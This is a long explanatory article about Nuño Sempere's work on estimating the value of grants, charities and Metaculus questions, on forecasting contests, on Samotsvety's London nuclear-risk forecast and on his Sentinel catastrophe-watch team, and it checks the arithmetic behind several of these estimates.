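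Participants had also read the same briefing, which included some of Sempere's own opinions. He wasn't very worried that this had anchored them, because an anchor does no harm if it leads to accurate answers. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, disagreed, pointing out that Sempere would naturally think the anchor was accurate because the opinions were his own. Sempere did say that in a future experiment he would keep the briefing closer to facts and sources.

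Another commenter thought that asking for ranges had made the task harder for little benefit. For example, someone who thinks a line of research has an 80% chance of being useless may not know whether to cut their estimate to a fifth or put most of the probability near zero. Sempere replied that the first gives an expected value and the second describes the possible outcomes, so the choice depends on what the estimate is for. He granted that single numbers might have been better in this experiment, but he still wanted longtermists to aim for distributions, which can show whether more research would be worth paying for.

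Moss also doubted that ranges were worth the trouble, on the grounds that inconsistencies between a person's answers already show how uncertain they are. Those inconsistencies show how noisy the person's judgment is, but someone can be perfectly consistent and still know very little about what a grant achieved.

The whole exercise took an estimated 20 to 40 hours, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. Sempere calculated that at this rate, 0.5 to 2 full-time workers could evaluate all of effective altruism's grants, which he estimated at 300 to 1,000 a year. But he had picked people who already knew Open Philanthropy's grants, because the research would otherwise have taken too long. Evaluating hundreds of obscure grants would take longer. Lifland would have preferred deeper evaluations of whole organizations and research agendas.

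### The path to impact of the Centre for the Governance of AI

The main alternative is to estimate each step between a project's work and the outcome that matters. Sempere tried this for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the group behind the Oxford grant. He gave a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030, a 30% chance that this would then happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that the builder would then be DeepMind. He also supposed that GovAI raised the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50% to 55%. GovAI's effect on existential risk is then:

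0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.16 percentage points

Sempere published 0.081, which is half as much. He seems to have also multiplied by the initial 50%, which the rise from 50% to 55% already reflects.

He then replaced the single numbers with ranges and lowered GovAI's effect on the chance of a good outcome to between 0.1 and 10 percentage points. He reported a result of 0.52 percentage points, but the mean of the published model is about 0.052, so he may have misplaced a decimal point. To put a dollar value on GovAI, he used a different figure, 0.72 points. At $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 points of risk, a price range Zhang had suggested, this comes to $7.2 billion to $72 billion. Using 0.052 points gives $520 million to $5.2 billion. Even $520 million is more than a thousand times the $430,000 Oxford grant, so the arithmetic mistakes don't change Sempere's conclusion that GovAI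 was an outstanding opportunity.

The conclusion depends much more on how far GovAI improved the odds. Sempere had used Allan Dafoe's account of AI governance for the path to impact, and he chose five points mostly because Dafoe had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. Lifland found the estimate too optimistic and said it left out GovAI's most important route to impact, building the field of AI governance. Sempere called his method crude but still thought the estimate meaningful.

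Still, anyone can find these errors because all the factors are visible, whereas readers have no way to check Yagudin's estimate that one work is 33 times as valuable as another. This was also why Sempere changed his mind about estimating final outcomes such as existential risk. He had assumed it would take too much work, but now thought it was possible with some effort. He recommended modeling the path to impact for important decisions and making quick comparisons for smaller ones.

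### Relative values for animal charities

Sempere still thought ratios were useful for storing estimates, even if asking people for them directly worked badly. QURI illustrated this with the value of $1 and $5. Suppose $1 buys someone between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life, and $5 buys between 0.005 and 500. If a program treats these ranges as independent, $5 could be worth anywhere from 0.0015 to 17,000 times as much as $1. But $5 should be worth about five times as much, and a program can preserve that relationship by calculating one value from the other.

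In *Relative values for animal suffering and ACE Top Charities*, Sempere (2023) applied this format to charities that Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) had chosen using a scoring rubric. He first valued a year of life for several kinds of animal relative to a healthy year of human life. For a farmed cow, he gave a 10% chance of a value below −0.2 and a 10% chance of one above 0.1, including positive values because he thought it quite possible that such cows have lives worth living. He then modeled the value of three reference projects step by step and estimated the value of the other charities as multiples of those, or as a mixture of such estimates.

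One reference project was the Fish Welfare Initiative. Sempere assumed that it had helped 1 to 2 million fish and a similar number of shrimp, with an improvement worth 5% to 50% of each animal's lifetime. He treated all the fish as salmon because facts about salmon were easy to look up. His formula divides the value of a year by the animal's lifespan, but multiplying the two would give the value of a whole life. If he defined the values for salmon as he did for cows, and the fish live for two years, dividing makes the charity's work look a quarter as valuable as his assumptions imply.

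He described the estimates as his personal values after brief reflection and rated them at most one star out of five. By the time he published them, he had taken a leave of absence from QURI.

### Language models as raters

Gooen had wanted to automate this kind of rating from the start. In a 2021 comment on the prize-winner estimates, he said a large enough set of human examples could later help people train machine learning systems to value many more documents. He later proposed a contest in which people would rank 20 to 100 projects and defend their rankings. A language model would read all the entries and produce its own ranking, and the entry closest to that ranking would win. He expected mediocre results at first, but thought using human judges instead might double the cost.

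Gooen chose rankings because full relative values would need much more software. The six researchers had also agreed most closely on rankings in March 2022. But a funder can't learn from a ranking whether the top project is worth twice as much as the next one or a thousand times as much, which is what the researchers had disagreed about.

In 2026, the Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen* page listed a project by Gooen on using language models to evaluate documents about longtermist strategy. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluations of research by six leading models with paid experts' reviews from The Unjournal, an organization that publishes such evaluations. David Reinstein, who works there, had asked Sempere in 2023 whether he knew a good way to break down the value of research, because multiplying the chance that a finding is true by its value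 if true seemed inadequate to him.

*Just Ask the Model* cites earlier work which found that language models tend to bunch their scores in a narrow range and let their overall impression of a work affect every score. Bunching would be a serious problem for valuing research, because even Moorhouse, whose range was the narrowest, thought the best work was worth 100,000 times as much as the worst.

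## Forecasting questions, the newsletter, and work after QURI

In October 2021, Sempere published *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions*, which examined whether the site's questions changed anyone's decisions. Metaculus is a site where people give probabilities for future events, many of them in science, AI and world politics. It had received EA grants in 2019 and 2020.

### What a Metaculus question is worth

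Sempere drew a random sample of 200 questions from the 1,818 that had enough predictions to count, and scored each one on three scales.

| Scale | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision relevance | 0: almost certainly changes no decision | 4: someone will read the forecast and act differently |
| Fit for forecasters | 1: a forecast doesn't solve the problem | 4: perfectly suited to forecasters |
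| Scope | 0.5: a detail of one organization | 5: many nations, or a few very important ones |

He then multiplied the three scores, so a question could score from 0 to 80. A question about whether a wildfire will reach a certain part of California this year gets a 2 for scope on Sempere's scale. If residents would act directly on the forecast (4), and forecasters are useful but not uniquely suited to making it (3), the question scores 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. A question about war between the US and China gets a 5 for scope. If forecasters are perfectly suited to answering it (4), but the forecast has only a remote link to any decision (1), it scores 1 × 4 × 5 = 20.

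Sempere admitted that multiplying the scores was inelegant. One commenter tried adding them instead and found that the order of the top half hardly changed. The scope scale probably distorts the results more than multiplication does, because a global question gets only five times the score of a local one, though it may affect a million times as many people. Sempere suggested that counting the people affected would be more robust.

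Ten questions in the sample got the full 80. For the sake of argument, he supposed that good forecasts on each were worth $2,000 a year, and that questions like these made up 80% of the site's total value. The sample then had to be scaled up to the whole site:

$2,000 × 10 × (1,818 ÷ 200) ÷ 0.8 ≈ $227,000 a year

Sempere rounded this to $225,000. The scoring only picks out the ten best questions, and the result is otherwise proportional to the $2,000, for which he gave no evidence. In the comments he said the total could be too high, particularly if nobody changes a decision because of Metaculus. He proposed that the EA community estimate the value of the questions each year and pay the site accordingly, which would give it a reason to write more useful ones. He didn't want funders to pay exactly $225,000.

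His main finding was that most questions do not directly influence decisions. Some are too narrow, such as the winning time in the women's 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. Others, such as whether Israel will recognize Palestine by 2070, concern events so large that he thought readers could not affect them. A commenter disagreed about the large events, arguing that a map of booby traps is useful even to someone who can't disarm them, and that a forecast about Israel and Palestine could affect how much to spend on reducing tensions there. The objection seems right, and it fits Sempere's own scale, which measures whether a forecast changes decisions, not whether anyone can change the event.

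But Sempere was guessing at what readers do. The commenters suggested asking them whether they look at Metaculus questions, whether the questions seem relevant to their decisions, and whether a forecast has ever changed a decision. People may misremember, but their answers would be better evidence of decision relevance than an outsider's score. Language models can now write and resolve forecasting questions at scale, which makes questions easier to produce but doesn't show that anyone acts on the answers.

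The estimate also left out other ways Metaculus might be useful. Employers can find good forecasters there. A question on whether any country will ban livestock farming by 2041 let readers check the confident claims of an animal rights group. And the site may matter most at the start of an emergency like COVID-19.

Another commenter pointed out that a forecast can defeat itself if a government reads the warning and prevents the event. One reply in the thread suggested asking two conditional questions, such as how far a disease would spread with a certain measure and how far without it. Only one question can resolve, so nobody can score the other. Whoever asks has to trust the forecasters to try equally hard on both.

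### The Forecasting Newsletter and the incentives in contests

Sempere launched the Forecasting Newsletter in early 2020, before his main work at QURI, and it remained his own publication. The monthly issues focused on forecasts made by human judgment and collected news from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, press coverage, and recent blog posts and research. The newsletter also ran longer pieces, including reviews of 2020 and 2021, an article on who funds forecasting, and a postmortem on the fall of Kabul. One 2022 issue, *Nuclear Risk Forecasts*, was devoted to a single forecast.

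The newsletter gained a few thousand subscribers. It took a lot of work. Sempere later listed two issues as an example of what a client could get for 100 hours of his time. By October 2026, he had written in his EA Forum profile that he had abandoned the newsletter and recently restarted it.

Sempere wrote repeatedly about how forecasting contests can reward people for something other than accuracy, in large part because they give prizes to the top few places. He lists two pieces on the subject among his research, *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* and *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*.

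Many contests use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a contest has one question, about an event with an 80% chance of happening. A forecaster who honestly says 80% can expect a score of:

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

Someone who says 100% can expect a score of 0.2 × 1² = 0.20, which is worse. But if a hundred others all say 80% and only the best score wins a prize, the exaggerator has an 80% chance of winning it alone, while each honest forecaster has a 20% chance of sharing it with the other 99. Adding questions makes exaggeration riskier but doesn't remove the temptation, especially for someone who is behind. Such prizes also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know, since a rival who learns it may overtake them. This hurts the organizer,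 who usually wants the best joint forecast and doesn't care who wins.

### Samotsvety and the risk of a nuclear strike on London

Sempere competed in these contests himself. He founded the forecasting group Samotsvety, according to a 2024 funding memo from Sentinel, the organization he later set up. Samotsvety was active during his years at QURI, and another member, Misha Yagudin, took part in both of the 2022 rating experiments. The group won the first two seasons of CSET-Foretell, a contest run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), called the margin "absolutely obscene" and cited a relative Brier score about twice as good as the next team's. Lucky exaggeration, which could win a small contest, is unlikely to explain a lead this large.

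In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) estimated the risk that someone staying in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. Five members and three outside forecasters split the question into four steps. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear strategy researcher at the think tank New America, later gave his own estimates for the same steps.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
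|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, an informed resident has failed to get out | 25% | 70% |
| If so, the person dies | 78% | 78% |
| **Risk of death within a month** | **0.0024%** | **0.037%** |

Samotsvety estimated the risk at 24 micromorts, or 24 chances in a million of dying. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about 10 hours. The group did not recommend leaving London for a month, because the lost work and hassle would outweigh that for most people.

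The estimate of 24 micromorts depends heavily on how the group combined its forecasts. It dropped the highest and lowest, converted the other probabilities to odds (a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4), and took the geometric mean. The remaining six forecasts ranged from 7 to 61 micromorts. Including all eight cuts the estimate almost eightfold, to 3.1, because one forecaster put the risk at 0.0001 micromorts, or one in ten billion. It was sensible to drop a number so hard to defend two weeks into a war.

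Sempere published his own version of the calculation in Squiggle. For the first step he used Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has not happened in *n* years as 1 in *n* + 2. He counted 69 years from 1953, his starting date for Russian nuclear weapons, which gives 1/71 a year. He converted this to a monthly chance and then halved it, because he thought the rule tends to overestimate:

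½ × (1 − (1 − 1/71)^(1/12)) ≈ 0.059%

This is close to the group's 0.067%. The halving is a judgment call, though, and the rule knows nothing about the war in Ukraine.

Scoblic's total is about 15 times Samotsvety's, and most of the gap comes from the second and third steps. His central criticism was of the 18%, which implied an 82% chance that the nuclear war would stop short of London. Strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone can stop a nuclear war from escalating. Samotsvety thought Russia would hesitate to target so many civilians. Scoblic replied that Russian doctrine allows strikes on administrative and political centers, which makes a capital city a target even if Russia isn't aiming at its residents. He also pointed out that the "new de-escalation methods" the group had cited linked to a page about the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which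 dates from 1963.

Yagudin and Sempere answered that an open question doesn't have to get a probability near 50%. They listed four possible outcomes: a one-off accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe, and escalation to places like London. Someone with no further information would give each 25%. Scoblic objected that the result depends on how one draws up the list. Splitting containment in Ukraine into containment on one battlefield, in one region and in the whole country lowers the chance of escalation without any new information. He was right, which leaves the 18% resting on the forecasters' general judgment. Their other argument, that both sides would fear retaliation against their capitals, is stronger, but Scoblic thought the incentive to strike first might outweigh that fear.

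The disagreement about evacuation was partly a misunderstanding. Scoblic had imagined people trying to leave after a nuclear war had started in Europe. Samotsvety was writing for readers who had decided in advance which events would make them leave, and Scoblic agreed that such people had a better chance. He still wondered how many would follow their plan and stay away for months.

Yagudin and Sempere also thought Scoblic had started from too high a baseline. Luisa Rodríguez had taken a simple average of several estimates to put the risk of a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia at 0.38% a year, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 0.13%. Scoblic accepted the point and said it would lower his estimate a bit. But he had calculated his final figure without that baseline, by multiplying a 5% chance of a conventional war with NATO within a year by a 25% chance that such a war would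 turn nuclear.

These differences affect whether leaving London makes sense. Under Scoblic's estimate, staying for the month shortens expected life by about 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, which makes leaving a close decision. Scoblic noted that one could reasonably wait to see whether conventional fighting broke out first. Events didn't show which forecast was closer, because both gave at least a 99.9% chance that no nuclear exchange would happen that month. Samotsvety's contest record is some reason to trust its forecast, but that record comes from questions that, unlike those about nuclear war, resolve often enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes.

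Scoblic also thought that measuring nuclear war in micromorts and lost hours trivialized it, and was 95% sure that policymakers would ignore forecasts in such terms. But the post was for individuals deciding whether to leave, and Sempere later reported that people had found the numbers useful for making decisions.

In October 2022, Samotsvety (2022) published an update and corrected an aggregation error a day later. It guessed that readers would lose between 2 and 300 hours by staying in London for the next one to three months, a range too wide to be much help in deciding whether to leave. The update also recommended leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. This advice was probably more useful, because readers could follow it without a precise estimate.

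### Leaving QURI

Sempere seems to have left QURI in mid-2023, but he hasn't clearly said in public when or why. His last post on QURI's site is apparently from 31 May 2023. By 13 July, he was writing about his employment there in the past tense, in *Some melancholy about the value of my work* (Sempere, 2023). He said that his work was worth much less than it could have been, because the FTX Future Fund, which had used some of QURI's tools, no longer existed (it collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX), and Open Philanthropy showed little interest in his attempts to "estimate everything". This explains his disappointment, but he did not give it as his reason for leaving.

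The move was probably gradual. According to the log on his blog, *Measure is unceasing*, Sempere added a consulting page on 6 May 2023. The page let clients pay either QURI or his own firm, Shapley Maximizers, named after the Shapley value. It listed his reviews of longtermist organizations, the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees and criminal justice reform as examples of what he could do, and offered 100 hours of work for about $10,000. He did not want clients who would commission an evaluation and then ignore it.

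Sempere continued his evaluation work after QURI, now for paying clients, but less of the software carried over. He was dissatisfied with Squiggle, tried many other languages and wrote his own version in C. His EA Forum profile recommends another site as a more up-to-date alternative to Metaforecast.

### Sentinel

Shapley Maximizers was very profitable, and Sempere used some of the profits to start Sentinel, a team that watches for large-scale catastrophes. It was running by April 2024. Sempere's *History and origins of the Sentinel project* traces it to an earlier proposal by Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech for an emergency response team, which was meant to be larger and more prestigious but never came together. Sempere revived the idea in a cheaper form, with his own money and initial funding from three donors on Manifund.

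He moved in this direction for two reasons. He and Yagudin had seen the invasion of Ukraine coming about two weeks ahead and made around $19,000 on prediction markets, but they were disappointed that they had not helped more people get out. He had also become more pessimistic about forecasting AI, because forecasting works much better over short periods and works less well when nobody knows the right question to ask. He thought that threats years away may be impossible to picture, but that those a few weeks or months away might be visible.

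Sentinel's software searches the news for keywords, passes what it finds to a language model, and emails the forecasters if the model rates an item urgent enough. One forecaster leads the team each week. The forecasters discuss the news, estimate the chances of specific events, and publish a combined probability with a range in a weekly brief.

For example, the 20 April 2026 issue of *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* (Sempere, 2026) reported that Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release and that banks and regulators were examining the risks. The forecasters found three precedents, email worms from the early 2000s that they judged to have caused over $15 billion in damage. They gave a 14% chance (5% to 25%) that a cyberattack or campaign would do that much damage within a year. They gave a 1.6% chance that one would make the American stock market fall by at least 27%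 within ten trading days.

Neither event would be a catastrophe on the scale that worries Sentinel most, but both forecasts have deadlines, so readers can check them later. Estimates for rarer events can depend on one person. In the same issue, forecasters put the chance of an American civil war by 2030 at 2% if enough states joined a compact to elect the president by popular vote, and 1.6% if they didn't. One forecaster, whose estimate rose from 2.5% to 7%, accounted for much of that difference.

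In a fundraising post from around November 2025, Sentinel reported a Brier score of 0.178. Forecasting 50% on every question would score 0.25, but Sentinel had no good comparison because the score depends on how hard the questions are. Sentinel was spending about $300,000 a year, employed five part-time forecasters, and had $700,000 of the $1.6 million it wanted.

The post also estimated Sentinel's impact, much as Sempere had tried to value the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sentinel thought that with full funding it would avert 3.5 basis points of existential risk (0.4 to 11), where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. That is between 0.27 and 7.2 basis points per million dollars. For comparison, it supposed that $20 billion was available to prevent a 10% risk, which is 0.05 basis points per million. Even the low end of Sentinel's range is about five times that. Sentinel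 warned that its estimate might be too optimistic and invited readers to change the inputs, suggesting that they enter probabilities as beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. In the London model, Sempere had written the share of people a bomb would kill as `0.6 to 1`, which in Squiggle means a lognormal with a 5% chance of exceeding 100%.

Sempere was still running Sentinel in late 2026. As of July, Sentinel listed him and Rai Sur as its leaders, and him as one of its five forecasters. Reletter, a newsletter directory, counted 108 issues of the brief on its *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* page. By then software could do more of the forecasting as well as the searching. In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by several leading language models, and reported that the best models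 were approaching the accuracy of top human forecasters. Sentinel's forecasters had already agreed to help build software that captured their skills, so that they could spend more time deciding what it should watch.

Sentinel has had more difficulty acting on its warnings. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, Sentinel had warning a week before the attack and again the day before. Its emergency team partly convened but took no action. Sentinel believes that much of its impact depends on how people use its forecasts in a catastrophe, but it cut back on emergency response in 2025 for lack of money. In July 2026 it described the emergency team, whose members include David Denkenberger of ALLFED, as "somewhat inactive" and was still looking for someone to lead it.
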